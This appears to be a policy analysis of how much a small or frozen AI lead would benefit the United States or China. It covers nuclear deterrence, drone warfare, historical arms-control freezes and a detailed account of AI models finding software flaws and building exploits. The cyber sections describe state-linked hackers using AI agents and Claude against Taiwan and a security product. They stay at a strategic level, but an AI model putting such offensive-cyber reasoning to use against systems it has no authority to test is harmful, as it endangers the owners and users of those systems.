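AI might also weaken the effect that Gilli and Gilli describe. Anthropic reports that access to its Mythos Preview model helped the Firefox browser's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Debugging a fighter is harder than debugging a browser, and much of the difficulty of copying one lies in its engines and materials. Still, if a ceiling let both countries keep models like this, faulty software would be less of an obstacle for the country trying to copy the other's weapons.

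### What nuclear weapons rule out

Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors would find the country's submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

Political scientist James Fearon rejects this kind of argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need to destroy practically all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely even with superintelligence, unless it brings something like mind control.

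A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it required a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would have only a 37 per cent chance of working. Backup weapons would improve those odds, but the attacker could not be sure by how much.

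The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding launchers or decoys. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of finding each of ten launchers had about a 90 per cent chance of finding them all. With fifty launchers, that chance falls to about 60 per cent, and decoys would lower it further. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist suggesting that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer.

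Even in the submarine example, countermeasures are possible. Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai. A country facing a perfect missile shield could try to smuggle nuclear devices past it. These measures are dangerous, but they would make it very hard for an attacker to feel safe. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which makes them difficult to hack.

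Fearon's argument is more convincing below a ceiling, where nobody has to guess what a superintelligence might invent. Even then, AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed until the other side responded, and a government might act out of fear of such a strike even if the strike could not work.

Nuclear weapons also limit what a country can achieve with stronger conventional forces. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher even if its army is weaker.

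An AI lead could matter more in a limited war. Fearon suggests that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Time lags could matter there, because the United States would need time to hide and spread out its missiles. He guesses that such AI would favour the defender once both sides had it, because attacking troops must cross open ground where sensors can find them.

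### AI in recent wars

The United States has used AI in airstrikes in Iran. Steckler's paper finds that this brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. Iran is much weaker than the United States and has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. AI may have helped American forces strike faster, but hitting more targets does not necessarily make a government give in.

A lead can bring a larger advantage against a weak opponent. Fearon credits Azerbaijan's early use of drones with helping it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it had long disputed with Armenia. The drones had nothing like today's AI, and Armenian forces had little time to adapt.

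The war in Ukraine is a better guide to a fight between peers, although Russia is much larger. Both armies have used drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, according to Arbel and Tokson. Steckler cautions that drone autonomy still requires a lot of work from pilots.

People disagree about how much the new weapons have changed the war in Ukraine. Biddle estimated in 2023 that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. This looked to him like the continuation of an old trend. Tank losses were not unusual either. Each side had lost more than half its tanks in eighteen months, but Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting number in 1943 alone.

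Those figures are now old. The Atlantic Council's *The art of war is undergoing a technological revolution in Ukraine* describes a zone up to 25 miles deep along the entire front where drones destroy any troops or vehicles they find. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* says that the side that innovates and adapts first gains "an often insurmountable edge".

Drones have changed how soldiers fight in Ukraine, but they have not given either army a decisive breakthrough. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2026) describes unprecedented use of AI software and autonomous systems alongside trenches and static front lines. Ukraine has had far better access to Western technology than Russia, but Russia has stayed in the fight with smuggled parts, countermeasures and greater numbers.

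Both armies in Ukraine have had years to adapt. A war over Taiwan might be decided in its first few weeks, and a capability that only one side had fielded could matter much more there because the other side would have little time to adapt. But the attacker would rely on AI that it had never used against an equal opponent, in an operation it could not fully rehearse.

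## What does a lead of a few months yield in cyber operations and intelligence?

Governments routinely break into each other's computers without going to war, so there is more evidence about the effects of a small AI lead in cyber operations than on the battlefield. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government networks faced 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025. For several months in 2026, American companies had models that were much better at breaking into software than those of any known foreign rival.

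### The Mythos episode

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use it. Until recently, only a few experts were good at both.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the best human experts at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

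Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws before anyone else had a similar model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Anthropic also briefed senior federal officials before the announcement and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, got access.

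Other countries had to wait for Mythos. Large American banks had it by 21 April, when Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that European banks would be next. Anthropic refused access to European Union regulators, according to Semafor. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) reported that on 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

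A week later Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to vetted organisations and a version with safeguards, Fable 5, to everyone. *Anthropic vs Washington* (eWeek, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off worldwide. The government lifted the order at the end of the month. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If they were right, the US had exclusive access to the model for about two months.

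China's government was worried too. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

### How soon others caught up

OpenAI was close behind Mythos Preview from the start. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two or three months ahead of that trend.

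Chinese developers took longer to catch up. In July the British government's AI testing institute, AISI, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models four to seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test that uses known software flaws, and beat Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI had found in June that CyberGym was too easy to separate the best models. On a harder test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 was behind both Fable 5 and OpenAI's best model.

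Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gives the best overall estimate. In May it put open models in general an average of four months behind the best closed models. On 16 October it put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Counting back from August, that would make GLM-5.3 about as good as the American models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. A Chinese agency may have a better model that no outsider has tested.

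Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued in June that progress in open models had already made the debate over access to Mythos moot. The October estimate suggests this argument was premature. Restricting the model seems to have given defenders about half a year of extra time.

### What repairing flaws first achieves

The most visible use of the head start was fixing software flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said models like Mythos did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

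Repairing software flaws gives the leader very little lasting advantage. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects users in Beijing as well as in Washington, and the NSA can no longer use the flaw. The leader gains more from repairing software that only it uses, such as a bank's own payment system, but the follower can do the same for its own banks once it has an equally capable model.

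It isn't clear that this required the best model. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in free use, so part of the surge may reflect the funding for the search rather than the model's ability. The security company AISLE found that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used other AI tools before Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

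Repairing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A follower with a weaker model can therefore learn from the leader's repairs and attack anyone who is slow to install them.

### HAWK, a weakness that everyone learned about together

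A digital signature is a code that proves who sent a message or software update. Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a signature method designed to resist future quantum computers and a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a much faster attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

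The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and some companies, and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no systems were at risk. A few people had known about the weakness for some weeks before it became public.

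An intelligence agency might have kept the weakness secret and hoped that a rival would adopt HAWK. It could then have forged signatures, for instance to pass off a hostile update as a real one. But a new standard takes years to come into use. If China was six or seven months behind, it could probably have found the same weakness before anyone was using HAWK, and the $100,000 cost would not have deterred it. A secret weakness would be more valuable in a method already in use, especially an encryption method, because an agency could also read messages it had intercepted and stored years before.

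### What is left after using flaws first

The other use of a head start is to break into systems before defenders repair their flaws. An attacker can then copy data or install a backdoor that still works after the repair.

Most of the public evidence on this question comes from the side that is behind in AI. Lee describes an attack on Taiwan in early July in which up to eight AI agents, built from open-source tools, worked for four days. They mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Investigators suspect hackers linked to China but could not tell which model the attackers had used. Lee also cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-linked groups more than double the volume of their attacks with the help of DeepSeek and other open models.

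A follower can sometimes use the leader's models. Martin reports that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates in Hunan, used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

The United States' gains are harder to determine. The NSA had Mythos, but if it used the model to get into Chinese networks, neither government would be likely to announce it. The lack of known American break-ins is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. By September, cyberattacks had not risen in proportion to the record number of flaws reported.

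The gains from a head start differ greatly in how well they survive once the follower has an equal model.

| Gain during the head start | After the follower draws level |
|---|---|
| Repairs to software that both sides use | No advantage, since the repairs protect both |
| Repairs to the leader's own systems | The follower repairs its own systems too |
| Flaws the leader has kept secret | The follower finds and repairs many of them |
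| Hidden access to the follower's networks | It lasts until the follower finds it, which is now easier |
| Stolen data | The leader keeps it, but it slowly goes out of date |
| Influence over countries that want the model | They can turn to another supplier |

The influence from the lead faded before China caught up. According to Semafor, OpenAI offered the European Union access to its own latest model, and the French company Mistral was reportedly in talks to supply European banks.

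### Do the flaws run out?

A ceiling would give both sides years to search the same software for flaws with models that were no longer improving. One view is that defenders would eventually find nearly all the flaws those models could find. Another is that programmers keep writing new software with new flaws, so a better model would always have something to attack.

The value of a lead depends on how many software flaws each side can find. Suppose a government's software has 100 serious flaws. The attacker finds some share of them, the defender finds and repairs some share, and chance alone determines which ones each side finds.

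| Attacker finds | Defender repairs | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% (leader) | 50% (follower) | 45 |
| 50% (follower) | 90% (leader) | 5 |

When both sides improve together, attackers do better at first and then worse. A lead is worth a lot in the middle, where the leader has 45 ways in and the follower has 5. It is worth much less near the end. If the leader finds 99 per cent of the flaws and the follower 90, the leader has about ten ways in and the follower about one. Similar models would also tend to find the same flaws, leaving attackers with fewer ways in than the table shows.

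New software keeps the number of unrepaired flaws from falling toward zero. If there are 5,000 flaws at the start and defenders repair a fifth of the remaining ones each month, about 340 are left after a year and 24 after two, assuming no new software. If 100 new flaws arrive every month, the number falls to about 800 after a year and eventually settles at 500. If developers check their code with the same AI before releasing it, and only 10 new flaws a month get through, the number settles at 50.

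So the flaws never run out completely, but careful developers could make them scarce. The curl result fits this, since repeated checking had left Mythos very little to find. A capability ceiling would also help. In a race, each new model may uncover flaws that the last one missed, and the search starts again. Under a ceiling, those flaws would stay hidden from both sides unless human experts found them or someone ran a much longer search. The country with more compute could run more of these long searches.

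A freeze in place is worse for the follower than a common ceiling. The leader's model would keep finding vulnerabilities in each new software release that the follower's could not, so a cyber lead could last as long as the agreement did. Under a common ceiling, the lead would shrink as the follower caught up.

Much software is poorly maintained, however. Hospitals and factories often run old machines that rarely or never get updates. This is a problem for defence, but it gives the leader little advantage, since an older model can break into neglected systems too. The better model matters most against targets whose defences can stop the follower's model but not the leader's. Under a ceiling, the number of such targets would probably shrink.

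### Whether better intelligence needs a better model

Stolen data is useful only if someone can interpret it. OpenAI's paper on international security, discussed earlier, lists a better understanding of rivals as one way AI could shift power. Agencies say little about how they use AI for this, so much of the answer has to be inferred from the nature of the work.

A small lead probably helps least with translation. Once a model translates well enough for an analyst to trust it, a slightly better one adds little, and compute limits how many hours of recordings the agency can process.

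Sifting depends more on the quality of the model. An agency might collect a million messages, 100 of which matter. If its model catches 90 of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, analysts have about 10,000 messages to read, which takes 20 days at 500 a day. If a better model catches the same 90 but wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest, they have about 1,100 to read, which takes just over two days. A lead of a few months could conceivably make that difference. In its study of Mythos, Epoch AI thought the model was better at finding flaws largely because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

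Forecasting is more often limited by the data. A model can detect that a rival is moving fuel and blood supplies towards a coast if satellites have photographed them, but not a decision that the rival's leader hasn't yet made or has told only two people about.

Analysts are also a limit, because someone has to decide whether to believe the model. In Anthropic's cryptography work, for example, Mythos found the HAWK attack and also a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic reports that the model needed about a week to find the AES attack, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not cryptographers, and specialists would have been quicker. But a claim about what China's leadership intends, drawn from thousands of documents, is much harder to check than an attack on a cipher, which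 can be checked step by step.

An agency may also be unable to use its own country's best model as it likes. According to eWeek, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and objected in particular to the bulk processing of location and web-browsing data that companies sell. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. The courts first blocked the ban, then sided with the military. Claude was by then part of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, so the armed forces were trying to drop a leading American model during a war with Iran.

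### Does better information compound?

One success can lead to another. A spy can use personnel records to decide whom to approach, and one stolen password may give access to ten more accounts. But information goes out of date as people change jobs and passwords, and each new operation risks exposing the others. Lee recounts the FBI's claim that a Chinese contractor group ran hacking operations from 2018 to 2026, with NASA and the US Senate among its targets. In August the Justice Department seized the web domains used by the group's tools.

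A simple formula shows what compounding would require. Let I be the amount of useful information an agency holds, c the amount it collects each year by ordinary means, r the extra amount that each unit helps it get in a year, and d the share that goes out of date. The yearly change is

c + (r − d) × I

If r is larger than d, the total grows faster and faster. If r is smaller, the total settles at c / (d − r), which is 500 when c is 100, d is 30 per cent and r is 10 per cent. Better AI that raised c by a fifth would bring the total to 600.

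Nobody has measured r or d, but the great powers have spied on each other for decades without any of them gaining an overwhelming advantage, which suggests that r is usually below d. If so, a lead in AI would give the leader more information while the lead lasted, and the extra would fade afterwards. In the example, about half of the additional 100 units would be gone three years after China caught up, though a weapon design or a list of a rival's agents might stay useful for much longer.

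## What happened when earlier rivals froze an arms competition with one side ahead?

No rivals have yet frozen AI, but governments have limited other weapons while one side was ahead. The United States and its rivals limited battleships in 1922, nuclear tests in 1963 and missile launchers in 1972. Each agreement restricted something the other side could count or detect, and the competition then moved to whatever the agreement had left unrestricted. A ceiling that limited models but not chips or adoption might likewise move the competition to chips and adoption.

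### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had expensive battleship programmes under way. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3 (treaty text, British foreign ministry (FCDO) archive, 1924). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the United States had room for fifteen ships of the largest size and Japan for nine.

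The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was close to a freeze in place, with some haggling over individual ships. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, the United States finished two ships that were over 90 per cent complete, and Britain built two new ones to make up for the age of its fleet. Apart from these, nobody was to build capital ships for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930 and reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the pause to the end of 1936.

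When the treaty was signed, America's lead was much smaller than the one it could have built. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* says Japan began the talks with 55 per cent of America's capital ships but only 18 per cent of its GDP. In proportion to GDP, Japan's fleet would have had less than 95,000 tons, not quite enough for three of the largest ships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted limits on his own fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs.

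The 5:3 ratio gave the United States a decisive lead over Japan on paper, but the United States had two oceans to defend. Under Lanchester's equations for combat, a fleet's strength rises with the square of its numbers, so fifteen ships would sink nine equally good ones and have twelve left. If the United States had kept six ships in the Atlantic, though, it would have had nine in the Pacific, the same number as Japan.

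The ratio in capital ships lasted until the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but navies put their effort into other ships. The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand defined a capital ship as a warship over 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. Navies responded by building cruisers up to those limits. The 1930 treaty had to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, and Japan got better terms for these, with 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines.

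The frozen lead was in battleships, which turned out to matter less than aircraft carriers. In 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. The United States won the war at sea largely by building far more ships and aircraft than Japan could, drawing on the economic advantage that the treaty had kept it from using in the 1920s.

### Nuclear tests in 1963

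The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground and build as many weapons as they liked.

American officials had argued for years about whether a halt to nuclear testing would protect their lead or waste it. The National Security Archive recounts that Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission under President Eisenhower, thought superiority depended on continued testing, as did senior Pentagon officials. According to a top-secret American study in ICAAD's archive, the Soviet Union would eventually reach technological parity whether or not tests continued. By 1963 supporters of a ban were arguing, contrary to Strauss, that it would let the United States "hold its nuclear technological superiority". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who were worried about Soviet cheating,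 summarised the supporters' argument in those words in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, made much the same case to the Senate that August. Real Time 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today* quotes him calling American nuclear forces "manifestly superior" and has him assuring senators that the treaty would maintain this superiority. He told them that the American lead in ballistic missiles would grow until 1966, according to Time's *Defense*, and that underground tests would allow satisfactory progress on new warheads. General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, told the same senators that he doubted the United States would stay ahead under the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 (FAS, *Senate Approves Test Ban*, 1963).

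McNamara's forecast was about missiles, which the test ban treaty didn't limit. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs published in Time, Henry Kissinger writes that the Soviet Union had as many long-range missiles and bombers as the United States by 1973. The American lead therefore lasted less than ten years. The test ban didn't preserve or end that lead, because the Soviet Union caught up by building more weapons.

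The treaty did freeze a Soviet lead. In July 1963, CIA director John McCone warned in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone* that a test ban would preserve the Soviet lead in bombs of 13 to 100 megatons. The Soviet Union had gained much of that lead in 1961, when it exploded a device of about 60 megatons after ending a moratorium that, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), had held for nearly three years. Nobody could contain an explosion of that size underground, so the United States couldn't catch up through the tests the treaty permitted.

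This Soviet lead mattered very little. The area that a nuclear explosion devastates grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield:

area ∝ yield^(2/3)

A 60-megaton bomb devastates only about 15 times as much area as a one-megaton bomb, while 60 one-megaton bombs could devastate up to 60 times as much. Many small warheads are also harder to destroy or intercept than a single large one.

Underground tests were well suited to developing small warheads. Each superpower held hundreds of these tests over the next three decades. The United States benefited, as its laboratories used them to make warheads light enough for one missile to carry several. According to a 1974 American record in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the Soviet Union had proposed limiting the size of underground tests, partly because the United States was "far ahead in testing".

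### Missile launchers in 1972

SALT I, the agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. A launcher is a silo on land or a tube in a submarine. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers on land and the United States had 1,054. The limits for submarine launchers were 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States.

The United States accepted fewer missiles than the Soviet Union mainly because it had stopped building more. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, explains that the United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and that its next submarine missiles were not due until the 1980s. Soviet forces were still growing, so a freeze at existing numbers stopped only the Soviet programme.

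The United States was ahead in MIRV, a technology that lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. According to the briefing notes, the Americans wanted to ban MIRV testing and deployment, which they thought they could check. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but refused the inspections this would have required. The talks on this point failed, and both sides stayed free to put as many warheads on a missile as it could carry.

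That freedom let the United States overtake the Soviet Union in land-based warheads. It put three warheads on each of 550 missiles and left one on each of the other 504, for a total of 2,154 warheads on 1,054 launchers. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers, and until it had MIRVs of its own, the missile on each could hit only one target.

The American lead in MIRVs lasted about five years, from 1970 until the Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s. The rule that had favoured the United States then began to favour the Soviet Union, whose missiles were bigger, with the largest able to carry up to ten warheads. Critics had seen this danger at the time. One objected, in testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), that the agreement let the Soviet Union have far more launchers and far more throw weight (the total payload its missiles can carry).

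SALT I is the closest of the three cases to a capability ceiling. It limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each one, much as a ceiling would limit a model's quality but not the number of copies. America is ahead in copies today, but China's large electricity supply could play the same role as throw weight and become a major advantage if China got enough good chips during a long freeze.

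### Kissinger's question

In Moscow in 1974, Kissinger was defending arms talks with the Soviet Union when he lost patience with complaints about who was ahead. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked, in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, and what could anyone do with it when both sides had so many weapons? He was just as dismissive in private that August, when he complained to President Ford that the "numbers games" over SALT missed the point (Wikisource, *Ford, Kissinger*, 1974).

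By 1979 he had changed his mind. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes his later view that American superiority had been valuable and that the prospect of Soviet superiority was concerning. He mentions in his memoirs that since 1945 the United States had relied on superiority to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces and its closeness to places such as Western Europe.

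Two articles in the January 2013 issue of the journal International Organization used data to address the question and reached opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that superiority helps even when both sides could retaliate. A state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a greater risk of one and wait for its opponent to back down. A simplified version of the argument shows how this might work. Let V be what a state gains by winning the crisis, C what a nuclear war would cost it, and p the risk of war if it stands firm. Backing down is worth zero. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as

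p < V / (V + C)

If V is 1 and C is 99, the state will accept a risk of up to 1 per cent. If superiority reduces C to 79, it will accept up to 1.25 per cent and should outlast an opponent that will accept only 1 per cent. But an opponent that cares twice as much about the outcome, with V at 2 and C at 99, will accept nearly 2 per cent. Superiority helps in this calculation, but an opponent that cares more can easily outweigh it.

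Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, doubt that nuclear threats are believable when a state wants to gain something rather than defend itself. If Pakistan used nuclear weapons on Kashmir, for example, it would contaminate the land it wants. For a threat against New Delhi to be believable, Pakistan would have to be willing to face sanctions, isolation and perhaps invasion for land it has lived without for decades.

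Kroenig used 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from an established dataset and divided them into 52 observations, each covering one state's result against one opponent. Sechser and Fuhrmann instead used a newer dataset of 210 demands that states had backed with a threat of force, whether or not anyone mentioned nuclear weapons. The success rates below come from Kroenig's last reply in the debate that followed and from *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book.

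| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises, 52 observations | 210 demands |
| Success means | A state achieved its basic goals | The target gave in to the demand |
| Stronger side | More warheads than its opponent: 53% | Has nuclear weapons: 20% |
| Comparison | Fewer warheads than its opponent: 15% | Has no nuclear weapons: 32% |

### Who had the better of the argument?

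The three political scientists argued about these results on the blog Duck of Minerva in March 2013. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II*, Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, no better than a coin toss. Kroenig answers in *Part IV* that in many crises neither side gets what it wants, so the fair comparison is with the inferior side. On that comparison, superior states achieved their goals in 11 of the 20 crises and inferior states in only 4. Kroenig is right that the coin toss is the wrong comparison, but the seven-crisis difference depends heavily on how one classifies each crisis.

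Several of the classifications are doubtful. *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, by Sechser and Fuhrmann, cites the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, which the Soviet Union won although the United States had more warheads. Kroenig pairs the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, which had small arsenals, so a case against the theory becomes four observations in its favour. In the Congo in 1964, the United States helped fly in Belgian troops to rescue hostages. The Soviet Union complained but conceded nothing, yet Kroenig counts the episode as an American win.

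Kroenig replies that allies don't always act together. In the Suez crisis of 1956, President Eisenhower pressed Britain and France to withdraw, so adding American warheads to theirs would make no sense. His main result didn't change when he left out every state with a nuclear protector. He also defends counting each crisis from both sides, because both might achieve their goals or both might fail.

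Kroenig (2013) criticizes the other study more harshly. He calls its results "bizarre" because they suggest that weak states are better at making threats than strong ones, and he concludes that something must be wrong with the dataset. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that researchers should judge a dataset by how it was collected, not by whether the findings are surprising. They add that weak states often have good reasons to resist a powerful challenger, such as protecting their reputation. Kroenig objects that this doesn't explain why weak states' threats would work more often.

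Nuclear-armed states made about 50 of the 210 demands and succeeded 10 times. They would have succeeded 16 times if they had matched the other states' success rate. A difference of six is too small to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but the result is hard to reconcile with nuclear weapons giving a large advantage.

Later studies mostly weaken the case for superiority. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result depended on arbitrary modelling choices. Having a secure force that could retaliate after an attack predicted success more reliably. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* reports that a superior arsenal doesn't make nuclear-armed opponents start fewer crises. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, examined the records of four crises that supporters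 of superiority often cite. They conclude that the leaders found superiority irrelevant at best and sometimes a source of dangerous pressure.

*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin, 2023) is a partial exception. It finds that superior states win more often when the two arsenals are similar in size, but not when one is far larger. Fanlo and Sukin argue that a far weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins, and that one that doesn't probably has so much at stake that it will take enormous risks.

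The political scientists Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser think both sides in the 2013 debate mostly studied the wrong cases. In *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), they find only ten occasions since 1945 when a state used a nuclear threat to demand a change, and count about 30 per cent as successes. Their article *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) separates threats the target could anticipate from those that surprised it. A government that knows about its rival's arsenal takes it into account before entering a crisis, so the arsenal can't be used to predict who will back down. A surprise can still change the outcome, as the atomic bomb did for Japan in 1945.

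If the same is true of AI, a lead that both governments have measured and written into a treaty would be a poor tool of coercion, because China would already know about it when deciding which disputes to enter. A capability that inspectors had missed, such as skill at disabling air defences, would be more likely to change the outcome of a crisis.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Kissinger's question is much easier to answer for AI. Once a country can destroy its enemy after absorbing an attack, another thousand warheads add very little, and they never make its factories more productive. AI is useful every day, and a country would get the gain in output, even if only one or two per cent, without threatening anyone or winning a crisis. The studies of nuclear coercion do not cover this kind of benefit.

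An AI lead that earns money in peacetime could also finance other kinds of power. Battleships and warheads cost money to maintain, which left governments less to spend elsewhere, while AI that earns more than it costs leaves a government more to spend on ships, missiles and research. That money could speed up the kind of move into unrestricted fields that followed each of the three agreements. Better AI might also have helped both navies design cruisers in the 1920s, though it would not have stopped Japan from building them.

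Models are also much easier to copy than weapons. The Soviet Union needed about five years to match American MIRVs even though it knew they were possible, while a rival that stole a model could close the gap at once. The three historical leads lasted for years partly because the weapons were hard to make, so a frozen lead in models would probably be less durable than these cases suggest. They are a better guide to a lead in chips, which also depends on factories that take years to build.

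Everyday use would make an AI freeze harder to keep within fixed limits than earlier arms freezes. Companies had no commercial use for battleships or hydrogen bombs, and governments controlled nearly all of the weapons they agreed to limit. Private companies own most of the AI that a ceiling would cover, and millions of people would keep looking for better ways to use it. Negotiators in 1972 could count missile silos from space, but negotiators of an AI freeze would have no similar way to count the ideas many companies had for using the same software.

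## What is a frozen lead worth if the freeze ends?

The naval limits of 1922 and the missile freeze of 1972 both had an end date, and an AI freeze would probably end too. Astral Codex Ten gives two more precedents. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine undid them, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

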